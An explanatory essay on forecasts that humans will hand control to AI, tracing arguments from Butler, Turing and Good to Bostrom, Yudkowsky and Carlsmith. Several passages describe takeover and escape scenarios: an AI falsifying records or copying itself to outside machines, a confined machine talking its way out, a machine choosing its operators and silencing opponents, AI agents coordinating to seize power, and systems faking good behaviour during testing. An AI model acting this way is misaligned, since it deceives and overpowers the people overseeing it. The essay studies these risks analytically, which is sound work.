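# Handing control to machines: what forecasts of a critical transition point assume, and how they are contested

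## What does it mean to say that humans will hand control to machines?

Some people who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) expect a handover, in which the power to settle important outcomes passes from humans to AI systems, whether or not anyone chooses it. Some of them also expect a critical transition point, a supposed moment after which humans no longer steer events and cannot regain the ability to do so. In *AI: 'Handoverism'*, Parekh (2026) quotes a November 2026 post by the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who says that plenty of people in AI circles think humans "should—or inevitably will—hand control of the world over to AI itself."

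Gurley's sentence could mean many things. If the machine is an AI system that sets drug doses, the sentence could mean that thousands of hospitals use such a system but are free to drop it the next year. It could also mean that a law makes the machine's dose final, that after twenty years nobody on the ward can work out a dose by hand, or that the system locks doctors out when they try to switch it off. Strong sales of dosing software are good evidence that hospitals will buy more of it, but almost no evidence that any system will lock a doctor out.

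Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that people conflate surrendering governance to AI with the more prosaic fact that AI systems are becoming able to do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, in a more automated way. His statement, which appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, answered the charge that he favours a handover. The charge was part of a dispute among AI company leaders that Mills (2026) had reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*.

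The hospital example is only slightly ahead of current practice. The newsletter *AI #175* quotes a post about UpDoc, a company that has announced a platform cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The platform's AI agents adjust medications and order laboratory tests under a physician's oversight.

### The basic vocabulary

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal and carries out the steps towards it. An agent managing a patient's blood thinner, for example, reads the patient's record, orders a blood test, waits for the result and changes the prescription, whereas a chatbot answers a nurse's question about the usual dose.

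Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best human experts at practically every intellectual task, including strategy and persuasion. A system that beats every pharmacist at dosing but can do nothing else is not superintelligent.

Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Those humans may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole, so calling a system "aligned" doesn't specify whom it is aligned with. A dosing system, for example, could do what the hospital's budget office intends while serving the patients badly.

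Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. It accounts for much of the urgency in these forecasts, because each generation might build the next faster than people could examine either. If the vendor let its dosing system design its own successor, the pharmacists who had spent a year learning the old version's mistakes would have to start again. In *Handing over humanity*, an essay about conversations with people in and around the San Francisco AI companies, Teslo (2026) reports that many there talk of recursive self-improvement as perhaps only a few months away.

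Human oversight means people monitoring an automated system with the knowledge, time and authority to correct or stop it. It comes in several strengths, which datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, sorts by where the human stands in relation to the system's cycle of decisions:

- With a human *in the loop*, the system proposes and a person approves or corrects before anything happens. The doctor signs for each dose.
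- With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The system changes the rate of a drip, and a pharmacist at a screen can stop it.
- With the human *out of the loop*, the system runs without direct human intervention. The pump adjusts itself all night and nobody is watching.

The portal describes a further arrangement, the human *in command*, in which people decide what the AI may do, set the acceptable level of risk, audit the results and can suspend the system. This works at a different level from the other arrangements. A hospital could have nobody in the loop at the bedside but a drugs committee in command, and it would be odd to say that the hospital had lost control of its medicines.

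Conversely, a doctor who signs for every dose without looking is only formally in the loop. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions influenced in this way by a system's recommendations. Where staff rely heavily on those recommendations, the supervisor wants the organisation to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to arrange its oversight accordingly. The supervisor also warns against assuming that operators have real authority to overrule the machine, because some fear the consequences if the machine was right and others feel unqualified to challenge it.

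### Four things that people run together

*Delegation* means letting a machine or another person do a task or make a decision while keeping the right to take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, notes that humans routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. A hospital that lets a system set every dose is still delegating if it can cancel the contract and go back to its pharmacists.

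Giving up the *right to decide* is a change in the rules. The hospital's board might forbid its doctors to overrule the system, or a legislature might forbid it in every hospital, even though the doctors may still be excellent at dosing. Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* (2026) imagines a political version, a constitutional amendment that allows an AI to run for president.

In *dependence*, people keep the formal right to overrule the machine but lose the ability to do it well. Any doctor may still overrule any dose the machine sets, but the hospital let its pharmacists go years ago and the younger doctors never learned the calculations. Bengio and colleagues call the society-wide version "passive loss of control", in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance. Dependence need not lead to loss of control, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes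 clear. Hospitals depend on the electricity grid, for example, but keep backup generators.

Humans are *overpowered* when a system successfully acts against people who are trying to stop it. For example, it might falsify the records or copy itself to machines that the hospital does not own. This is what most people imagine when they hear "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario more broadly, as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Their definition covers being overpowered but does not require a struggle. "Handing over" is a poor description of being overpowered, because the people involved are trying to keep control.

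One of these can lead to another. A hospital that delegates to machines may come to depend on them, and its board may then decide that human overrides do more harm than good. But each step needs its own cause, so a forecaster who predicts the later steps needs to explain why the earlier ones would lead to them.

### Six assumptions

In its full form, the claim that humanity will hand control to machines rests on six assumptions:

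1. "Humanity" holds control now.
2. Control is something that one party can transfer to another.
3. Machines can hold it.
4. The transfer has a date.
5. Nobody can undo it.
6. Nobody can avoid it.

None of them is obviously true, and the hospital shows where each might give way.

Control of a patient's drug dose today lies with particular people and institutions rather than with humanity as a whole. The doctor prescribes the dose within limits that a regulator, an insurer and the manufacturer helped set, and the patient mostly takes what the nurse brings. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. They also cite the more drastic objection that people never had control and so cannot lose it. A forecaster can answer that objection by specifying which people have control and what they control, but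 many forecasts specify neither.

The verb "hand" suggests that control passes from one party to another. Authority can pass this way, as when a hospital board signs a policy that moves the right to decide. But when the last pharmacist retires, no skill passes to the machine, which acquired its competence separately. Humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues, who define control roughly as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, argue that AI disruption alone can cause this. For example, a hospital's dosing, ordering and billing systems, from three vendors, could react to one another in ways that produce shortages. The staff would no longer be able to reliably achieve their goals, but none of the systems would have gained that ability.

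A handover of control is easy to date when a contract sets it, but almost any other kind is hard to date. A hospital knows when it switched an AI system on, but it will not know when it became unable to manage without it. Even forecasters who mark a handoff on a timeline acknowledge this difficulty. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes its categories as "spectra rather than binaries" and presents them as binary for ease of communication.

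To assume that nobody can undo the transfer is to assume more than a bad outcome. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic means of restoring it. This is a stricter condition than having "no clear path" back. A hospital with no clear path back to human dosing might still return to it by hiring pharmacists from abroad and enduring a terrible year.

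Another question is whether the handover can be avoided. Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who says that "we cannot stop" superintelligence "at this point", and that once it exists "I cannot see any other option" for humanity than rule by an AI. A person could accept either claim without the other. The answer may also depend on who is trying to avoid the handover. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that OpenAI published as its author's personal view, describes hypothetical firms whose AI systems outperform even human competitors who use AI themselves. If human involvement only slows such firms down, managers and owners have a strong incentive to give up control, and across the whole economy competition leads humans to "forfeit their primacy over global commerce". This is a decent argument that one firm or hospital could not hold out alone, but it does not establish that a law binding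 all of them would fail.

The full claim is less probable than any one of its assumptions because it needs all of them to be true. Someone who gave each assumption an 80 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones were true, would give all six together a chance of about 26 per cent (0.8 to the sixth power). For a forecast that needed only three, the figure would be about 51 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but the difference between them is a good reason to ask how much a forecast has to assume.

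In some forecasts, humans choose to hand over control. In others, AI systems take it by force or deception. In a third group, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI gradually replaces them. The best-known statement of this view is Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

| Assumption | Humans choose it | AI systems seize power | Influence drains away |
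|---|---|---|---|
| Humans hold control now | Yes, or at least those who give it up do | Yes, enough that the systems have to defeat them | Yes, in the sense of some real influence |
| Control can be transferred | Yes | No | No |
| Machines can hold it | Yes | Yes | No |
| There is a date | Yes, or a series of dates | Usually | No |
| Nobody can undo it | Only if the forecast is of a permanent change | Yes, or it is a setback that humans may reverse | Only if the forecast is of a permanent loss |
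| Nobody can avoid it | No | No | No |

As the bottom row shows, none of these forecasts requires a takeover to be inevitable, although the word "inevitable" is often used. A person can think a takeover is likely and still think that a treaty would prevent it. The claim that there is a critical transition point assumes that humans are in control now, that they will lose control at a particular date, and that the loss can't be reversed. An argument against any of these assumptions counts against the claim of a transition point, but not against the drift forecast.

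### Prediction, warning and recommendation

In Gurley's sentence, "should" is a recommendation and "inevitably will" is a prediction, but the dash between them presents them as weaker and stronger forms of one opinion. Someone who predicts the handover claims that it will happen, someone who warns of it claims that it would be bad, and someone who recommends it claims that people should go through with it. A recommendation should preferably also include advice about when.

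The employee in Teslo's essay predicts a handover that he calls "not my preferred outcome", though better than everyone dying. *The Silent Consensus* presents a similar prospect as a warning and says explicitly that it is not a positive vision. Alexander defends a conditional recommendation. He rejects "successionism", the view that AI should take over even at the expense of human interests. He finds "handoverism" plausible, which is the view that humans should put their own interests first and that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well. Amodei rejects the recommendation outright, calling it a terrible idea to turn governance over to AI. Someone could agree with Amodei and still predict that a handover will happen.

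These positions constrain one another a little. A warning is useful only if people can avoid the handover or at least get a better version of it, so anyone who warns about a handover and also calls it inevitable needs to explain what people can still change. Inevitability is also not a reason to favour a handover. If every hospital is bound to adopt automatic dosing, the remaining choices concern terms and timing, but patients will not necessarily be better off.

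*Types of Handoff to AIs* predicts that those in charge of powerful AI will mostly hand over trust too early and decisions too late. Handing over trust means letting AI systems reach a position from which they could seize power if they tried. A hospital could make both mistakes with a dosing system. It could connect the system to every pump in the building before anyone had tested whether the system was safe, and still require a doctor's signature for each dose long after the signatures had stopped catching errors.

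## Who has predicted a handover, and on what grounds?

The forecast of a handover is about eighty years older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist. He asks what sort of creature will succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answers that people are building it themselves.

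Butler expects machines to overtake people through a kind of evolution. Machines descend from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. The watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day replace clocks entirely. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expects this power to do for machines what intellect did for humans. He predicts that people will find themselves the inferior race "in the course of ages" and gives no more exact date. The change happens without anyone deciding on it or losing a war over it. Humans end up in the position that horses and dogs are in now, and Butler thinks they will live comfortably, because the machines will need people to breed, feed and repair them.

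Butler closes by demanding the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this has become impossible, human servitude has already begun. This argument is somewhat weak because it treats being unable to give something up as proof of being ruled by it, and people depend on drains without being ruled by them. *Erewhon* (1872) offers a sounder version. It argues that suddenly taking away steam power would not return people to their old way of life, because the population has grown with the help of steam. The effect would be as though the population had doubled overnight with no extra food. That makes machines very hard to abandon even if they have no desires. But much depends on how quickly they are removed, since a society that gave them up over a century might manage.

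Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, mentioned *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He asked his listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible and to consider the consequences. Such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon outstrip human powers. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but he did not explain how greater intelligence would put them in charge. In another broadcast that year, he said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium. He also said that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that people would still feel humbled.

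Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, regarded this as comic-strip stuff, while others read it as satire with a serious point. The mathematician Norbert Wiener defended Butler's prediction in 1960, and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel wrote a refutation in response.

### The "last invention" and its missing condition

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing, gave the forecast its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

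People usually quote Good as concluding that the first such machine is the last invention that humans need ever make. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the quotation there, but Good's sentence goes on to require that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that writers almost always omit this condition, along with the opening claim of Good's paper that human survival depends on building the machine early.

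The cut makes Good seem to promise unconditionally that machines will do all the inventing from then on. He promises this only if people can control the machine, and he expects them to learn how from the machine itself. This is awkward because people who don't yet know how to control the machine would have to trust its advice on how to do it, so it must already be docile before anyone has a method for making it so. In 1965, then, Good predicted a machine that could take control from humans and hoped it would help them keep control, but he did not predict that they would lose it.

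Good's later writings are gloomier. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI risk, reproduces a 1970 passage in which Good explains why people could not rely on cutting the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, favouring well-paid older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and eventually locked up. People would follow a series of reasonable-sounding recommendations until no human was left to switch it off. In 1998, in a biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

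Good's note does not spell out how competition would do this, but Cade had done so in 1966, in a passage that lukeprog quotes. Cade imagines a government that has built a superhuman adviser. Restricting what the machine can know makes its advice worse, but restricting nothing more or less surrenders the country to the machine's judgment. Countries that surrender will outcompete those that don't, so every major power must eventually accept "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by rivals who already have them. In this scenario, governments hand over control knowingly because they fear each other more than they fear the machine.

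### Vinge and Bostrom

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium that NASA helped sponsor. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He called this event the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

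The end of the "human era" that Vinge predicts need not be a handover to AI. He says superhuman intelligence could emerge in computers, in large networks of computers and their users, in people who merge closely with their machines, or in people who improve their brains through biology. In the last two cases, some humans would still be in charge, at least if they still counted as human.

He argues that nobody could prevent or contain the event if it came through AI. Every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Containment would fail, he says, because the machine would think so much faster than its keepers. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A week for those masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner,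 who would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to their own release. Building rules into the machine would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its unrestricted competitors.

The competition argument is weaker than Vinge suggests. He says that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the result. But a government that expected the machine to end its own power would have a strong reason not to build it, and a reason to check that its rivals weren't building it either. Vinge himself leaves some room for choice, since he thinks people can influence how the transition starts even though they cannot stop it.

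The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a reason why a cleverer machine would try to take charge, something Turing had not provided. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as the culmination of a period in which researchers began to model AI systems as rational agents. In Bostrom's best-known example, someone tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system could make more by turning the earth into a factory, and would make fewer if its overseers interfered, so it has a reason to stop them even without any hostility towards people. Asking for only a million paperclips does not solve the problem, because the system can never be certain that it has counted correctly and could always use more of the planet for recounting.

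In this version, people lose control because they are defeated, perhaps by a single system with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to disempower everyone else. Bostrom does not commit to a date. Burden points out that the argument assumes a machine that maximises something, which humans, the most generally intelligent species known, don't obviously do.

### The drift argument

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician, murdered three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society. The Washington Post published his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in 1995 after he threatened to kill again unless a newspaper printed it. The manifesto, which he signed "FC", describes how people could lose control to machines without deciding to give it up or being defeated (FC, 1995).

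Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the passage to a wide readership by quoting it in his 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the future doesn't need us". According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), sensationalists seized on the quotation, although Joy's main concern was technology that copies itself destructively.

Kaczynski begins by supposing that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. He says explicitly that he expects neither that people will choose to give the machines power nor that the machines will seize it. His argument then runs as follows:

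1. Society's problems become more complex, and machines become more intelligent.
2. People let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. At that stage the machines are in effective control.
5. People cannot turn the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so would amount to suicide.

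Kaczynski's argument does not require a machine that is hostile or even has wishes of its own, so a proof that no AI system would ever rebel would answer Bostrom but not him. For example, a hospital's dosing system might do better than the pharmacists every year, and the hospital might let it do a little more each year. Every one of those decisions would be sensible and would benefit patients. The argument works best if the machines are reliable and obedient, because people will then trust them sooner.

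The argument still has weak points. The third step assumes that nobody deliberately keeps human skills alive or insists on systems that people can follow. The earlier steps do not seem to fully support the fourth. People who cannot calculate a dose can still decide whether the treatment should prolong life or relieve pain, and in that sense still control what the machine is for. A defender can reply that this choice means little if nobody can tell whether the machine is carrying it out. That reply works well where results are hard to judge, as in running an economy, but less well where patients visibly get better or worse. The last step covers only turning everything off at once, so, like Butler's remark about steam, it does not rule out replacing the machines one at a time.

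Kaczynski also considers what happens if people do keep control. He expects a tiny elite to control the large systems, while everyone else becomes superfluous and, at best, lives like a domestic animal. The drift toward machine control is therefore only half of his case. Kulveit and colleagues' work on gradual disempowerment is a much fuller modern treatment of the same possibility.

### How the dated forecasts have fared

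Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was more accurate about the method. When IBM asked him in 1960 to evaluate an early neural network, a system loosely modelled on brain cells that learns from examples, he judged such networks as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. He was too optimistic about the cost. He guessed that a machine of ordinary human ability could be made ultraintelligent for double the cost, but AI companies have since multiplied their spending many times over without building an ultraintelligent machine.

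Vinge's "within thirty years" deadline passed in March 2023, also without a superhuman machine. His wider window runs until 2030 and looks far more plausible now than it did in 2010. As of December 2026, AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Events have also not matched Vinge's description of failure, in which hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the runaway would never start.

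No machine is ultraintelligent by Good's definition yet, because even the best systems don't far surpass the best people at every kind of intellectual work. But the intelligence explosion he predicted requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and AI systems already do part of that work.

Burden reports that the astronomer Martin Rees once placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects the Singularity in 2045, at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". Rees compared their belief to the Christian expectation of the Rapture. They have turned out to be much nearer the truth about what machines can do than that comparison suggests. We can conclude very little about control from the evidence so far. Good and Vinge predicted when a machine would arrive, and inferred from its intelligence that people would need its help to control it, or could not control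 it at all. Whether the machine arrives early or late tests only the predicted date. Companies and governments still decide which AI systems to build, sell and withdraw.

### What experts expected in 2022

In the summer of 2022 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 experts whether AI-powered systems in 2035 would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" (Elon University, *Credited Responses*, 2023) of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Fifty-six per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes.

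The respondents were internet experts and "highly engaged netizens" who chose to take part, not a random sample, so the percentages describe only them. The word "easily" in the question also meant that anyone who thought people would keep control with some difficulty had to answer no. The organisers describe the 44 per cent as people who "hope or expect" that humans will be in control, but hoping and expecting are very different. The respondents answered before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the result reflects opinion just before most people had used a chatbot of that kind.

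Many of those who answered no said that powerful companies and governments have little incentive to let individuals control the systems they use. Others said that the technology is too complex and changes too fast for users to assert themselves, or that people value convenience and will go on letting opaque systems decide for them. Paul Jones, an information scientist, pointed out that people can override a search engine's defaults but mostly don't. Kaczynski had assumed that people would defer to machines because machines decide better. On Jones's account, they may defer because it takes less effort, so they could start handing over decisions well before machines make better ones.

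Those who answered yes expected regulation, new social norms and better digital literacy to catch up with the technology, as they thought these usually had in the past. Some added that companies would have to protect human agency to keep their customers. Henry Brady, a political scientist, predicted tremendous demand for ways to keep the most important decisions under human control.

Several of the longer answers do not fit the question. In Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, the forecaster Paul Saffo argues that AI systems will never be truly autonomous, because they "will always work for someone". He fears the people who own them. The futurist Jamais Cascio expects that the most common situation in 2035 will be people wrongly believing they are in control, because they choose freely from options that a machine has already narrowed down. Marcus Foth, another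 respondent, thinks it would be good to take decisions away from the humans who now make them. The 56 per cent therefore do not all expect machines to rule, and many of them expect some humans to have too much control over others.

### What stayed the same and what changed

Each of the main forecasts implies some answer to the obvious suggestion that people could turn the machines off.

| Forecast | Date | How people lose control | Why not switch the machines off? |
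|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | None | Drift | People will not or cannot give them up |
| Turing, 1951 | None for the loss of control | Machines outthink people | Doing so might work |
| Good, 1965 | Machine by 2000 | They may not, if the machine is docile | The machine could choose its own operators (added in 1970) |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Competition, then defeat | A confined machine would talk its way out |
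| Kaczynski, 1995 | None | Drift | It would amount to suicide |
| Bostrom, 2014 | None of his own | Defeat | The machine has reasons to prevent it |

The comparison with animals also lasted for more than a century. Butler compares future humans to horses and dogs, and Kaczynski compares them to domestic animals. Vinge says that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This is not a very good argument, because rabbits did not design humans, train them or choose which ones to keep, as people do with machines. Vinge admits that he has only analogies to offer for what follows the Singularity.

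The machine's character changed more. Butler's rulers are serene and kind, Good's machine might be docile, and Bostrom's is dangerous because it is indifferent to people. The timescale also shrank, from Butler's "ages" to Vinge's suggestion that the world might be unrecognisable within a month or two, or even a day or two. Butler described a whole kingdom of machines gaining ground day by day, so no single day mattered much. Good introduced the idea of a first machine that could improve on itself, and everything then seemed to depend on what people had done before they switched it on.

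## Must there be one decisive moment?

Good's first ultraintelligent machine has a more careful modern successor. The argument for a single decisive moment now starts from what an AI system could do if it tried:

1. At some point, some AI system will be able to disempower all humans if it tries.
2. From then on, humans stay in charge only if the system doesn't try, so their safety depends on its motives.
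3. If its motives turn out to be bad, people will not get a second attempt.

The ability in the first step is a decisive strategic advantage. An AI system could acquire it without anyone formally handing over control, or even noticing. The AI Futures Project calls letting this happen a "trust handoff."

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the argument its standard wording in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He says humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time it runs a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if unaligned. He accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, and he doesn't think alignment is impossible. If people could go back four years whenever an AI destroyed the world, he thinks they would find out within a century which ideas worked. He attributes nearly all the danger to the lack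 of such retries.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, restate the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in terms of a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. After it, the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work after it. Adler points out in a review of the book that Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence eventually; their complaint is that nobody can practise on one first.

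The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, explains why good test results may not predict how an AI system would behave once it could really take over. Suppose you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him the pretend dictator of your town and see whether he abuses the job. But the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence about what he would do with an army. An AI system in a laboratory is in a similar position. Researchers could try to convince a weak system that it has a real chance to take over, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system weak enough to be fooled is a different system from one that really has the chance.

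They also imagine that, while Newton's physics is still the best available, aliens promise Earth great wealth if it makes an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if it fails. Scientists could point to an enormous number of successful predictions. They would still fail because Newton's physics breaks down near the speed of light, and their only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

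This analogy shows that a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, but not that it usually does. Newton's physics was good enough to get people to the moon, which was also far outside the conditions in which it was first tested. The analogy can't settle the question that matters, which is whether the step from "before" to "after" is more like a trip to the moon or a trip near the speed of light.

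Some people hope to avoid the problem by having several superintelligences police one another. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity would get only one try at this arrangement too. People could rehearse it with weaker systems, but doing it with superintelligences would still be different from the rehearsal.

### What makes a try critical

The phrase "first critical try" makes AI sound more unusual than it is. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that any action is a critical try if it relies on an assumption whose falsehood would be disastrous. Sipping from a new bottle of water, for example, relies on the assumption that the water isn't poisoned, and someone killed by poison can't learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely.

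Anyone who wants a certain failure never to happen has to avoid it every time, including the first, and if the failure is extinction, nobody survives to learn from it. Carlsmith imagines a small experiment near a supervolcano that, on all the evidence, is extremely unlikely to set off an eruption. The researchers could not correct a fatal mistake, but this isn't a good reason to cancel the experiment. The lack of a second chance makes a failure worse but no more likely, so the argument for a critical try needs a separate reason to think that failure is likely.

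Carlsmith also says people can learn from failures that don't end the world. For example, they might catch an AI system trying to take over and study what went wrong. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by practising in conditions that are less dangerous but similar enough to the real ones. He thinks much of the worry about AI is a worry that nobody can practise this way.

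That differs from the claim that there is only one try, and it is much easier to dispute. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has accused Yudkowsky of often conflating the two. *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes this accusation, and a participant in its discussion thinks *AGI Ruin* mostly avoids the mistake. This seems fair, since *AGI Ruin* says that weaker systems provide information and then argues separately that the information won't be enough.

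Humanity could survive its first critical try by luck, although "getting it right" can also suggest that survival takes skill. Suppose the evidence about the volcano were less clear, and the researchers put the chance of an eruption at 10 per cent. Going ahead would be reckless, but the volcano might be safe whatever they did. Similarly, ordinary training might not produce AI systems that fake good behaviour in order to gain power later. Humanity would then survive, perhaps without knowing that the critical try had taken place.

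People might be wrong about a system's abilities as well as its motives. Many arguments that present AI systems are safe rest on the claim that a system couldn't do a certain kind of damage even if it tried. Relying on such an argument is a critical try with respect to the system's abilities. Carlsmith compares it to a hypothetical version of the first nuclear test in which the physicist Hans Bethe was less sure of his calculation that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

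### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Most discussions of the critical try describe one AI system against the world. Carlsmith thinks AI systems could become strong enough in other ways, and he sorts these by how much the systems would have to act together.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents | Avoidable, and people should try to avoid it |
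| Coordination | A set of AI agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate | Harder to avoid, though people might delay it |
| Short-term correlation | Nearly all humans would lose power if a set of AI agents each sought it within a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still |
| Long-term correlation | The same would happen if the agents each sought power at some point in a long period | Easier than the short-term kind |

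Roughly speaking, Carlsmith counts multiple AI instances as one agent if they share a causal history and work towards the same outcome in the world. Ten thousand copies of one model with the same goal would therefore be one agent, but two models from rival companies would be separate agents even if their goals happened to be similar.

To prevent a *unilateral* advantage, people have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single agent. This is difficult if one agent starts far ahead or improves itself very quickly, so Carlsmith worries about an intelligence explosion. But he can imagine a world in which power stays spread out and defences keep improving, so that a takeover by one agent would always fail.

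Unfortunately, the defences might consist mainly of other AI systems. A country might need a superintelligent system to protect its computers from a superintelligent hacker, and an AI army to hold off another AI army. These defences would prevent any single system from taking over, but they would also make people depend on many systems behaving well. All of the systems together might still take over, which would be a *coordination* advantage.

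Carlsmith doesn't think any set of agents is certain to get a coordination advantage. Some of the protection could come from AI tools that don't pursue goals, from ordinary technology whose workings people can check, or from human effort. Defence might also turn out to be easier than attack. Even agents with enough combined strength wouldn't have the advantage if they couldn't coordinate, and he considers research on this neglected. He still thinks some set of agents will probably get this advantage eventually if AI development continues unabated, because highly superintelligent agents would interact in ways humans couldn't follow.

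Agents that are prevented from coordinating can still have a *short-term correlation* advantage, because they can all act at about the same time for the same reason. A war or natural disaster could make a grab for power more promising for many of them at once. One agent's attempt could also prompt the others to join in, even if they are competing with each other, either because it creates an opening or because they want a share of the result.

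The *long-term* version doesn't require the agents to act at nearly the same time, which makes it more worrying if it exists. But it is easier to prevent, because people have more time to correct each attempt before the next. If two systems seek power six months apart, people may have fully dealt with the first before the second starts, which they could hardly do if the gap were two days.

Nobody today could take over the world without other people's cooperation, but some groups could take over their own countries if all their members tried. In many countries, the army has for generations been able to overthrow the government. Citizens live with a continuing risk of a coup, which depends on what officers want, whether they trust each other and what they expect to happen afterwards. They don't usually speak of a critical moment when the army became strong enough. Carlsmith suggests asking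 how much of people's comfort about such groups comes from the groups' good motives and how much from other things, and whether those other things would also restrain AI systems.

### Why correlation matters so much

The chance of an AI takeover can depend heavily on whether AI systems act together. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten AI systems, that a takeover needs at least seven of them, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of seeking power during some period.

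If the systems behave independently, the chance that at least seven seek power is the sum, for k from 7 to 10, of C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k systems out of ten. This comes to about 9 in a million. If the systems are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them seek power or none does, the chance is 1 in 10, about 11,000 times as high, even though each system's own chance of seeking power is 1 in 10 in both cases.

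The risk can rise even if the systems are not identical and do not communicate. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a severe crisis. In a crisis, each system has a 70 per cent chance of seeking power; otherwise, its chance is 1 in 30. Each system's overall chance is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least seven seek power is now about 6.5 per cent. Safety-testing the systems one at a time, in calm conditions, would make them seem safer than they are.

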